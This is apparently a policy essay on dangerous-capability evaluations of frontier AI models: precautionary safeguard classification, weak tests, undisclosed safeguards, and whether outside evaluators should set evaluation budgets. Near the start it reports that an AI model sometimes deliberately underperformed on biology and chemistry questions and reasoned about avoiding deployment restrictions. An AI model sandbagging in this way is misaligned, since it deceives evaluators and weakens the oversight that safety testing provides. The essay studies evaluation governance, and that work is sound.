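*Risky Business*, by the security organisation NTI, praises OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent and presents classification without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. Precaution avoids a long trial that might be inconclusive, and it doesn't depend on the model performing as well as it can. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, occasionally reasoning about how to avoid restrictions on its deployment. If the developer applies safeguards regardless of the scores, sandbagging can't remove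 them.

The main drawback is that nobody learns the model's true level, which is easy to forget once a label is in use. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity, while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Other developers and governments may need to know whether it can, especially if they expect a similar model to appear without safeguards.

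Precaution can also weaken the tests. Because CB-1 protections apply anyway, Anthropic chose to develop better tests for its higher threshold, CB-2, instead of upgrading its CB-1 tests, one of which had the faulty grading script. That was probably the best use of limited staff, but the company will know less about how far its models exceed the CB-1 threshold, and therefore about how much dangerous capability its safeguards must block.

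The approach also works only if adequate safeguards exist. CB-2 concerns models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer in that position can assume the model has crossed the threshold only if its protections are strong enough for the higher level. Otherwise, it must test further or hold the model back. Safeguards run by the developer also offer little protection once anyone can download the weights.

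Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the safeguards are adequate. After the launch of ChatGPT agent, one critic pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework requires at High, and argued that outsiders would find such a claim almost impossible to disprove. OpenAI has published only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the details could help attackers. That justifies withholding the full report from the public, but not from an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality.

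### Who should set the budget

A developer that sets its own evaluation budget decides how hard to look for reasons to delay its product. It can choose a launch date that leaves no room for an uplift trial, then report accurately that there was no time for one. The previous checks do little to prevent this, because the same company would choose the weights, select the audits and write the report.

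Charnock and colleagues argue for wider outside access to models. They don't argue specifically for outside control of evaluation budgets, but much of their case applies to both. Independent evaluators have no clear conflict of interest, and their different methods can expose blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. With continuing access to the same model, they can also repeat a developer's tests, which makes selective reporting harder.

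One argument against letting an outsider set the budget is that the outsider doesn't bear most of the burden and risk. The developer has to supply staff to supervise the work and secure the systems. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model or study its safety filters learn things that would help an attacker. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry technical knowledge between them.

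Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each task requires, and records of who opened which files. They concede that some more advanced tools for protecting confidential information are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use. They suggest that the benefits may still outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak, because a company that volunteers decides how much access to give, and may accept a week of testing but refuse a month.

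The objections about cost and security are much weaker against letting outsiders make some of the decisions than against giving them unlimited access. An outside body could set a minimum budget for severe pathways, draw the random audits, and keep a dated copy of the selection and pass marks from before testing begins. The developer could still run the sensitive tests on its own machines. This arrangement would prevent the developer from quietly dropping a test after seeing the results, though the outside body would still depend on it for honest estimates of how much compute or time each test needs.
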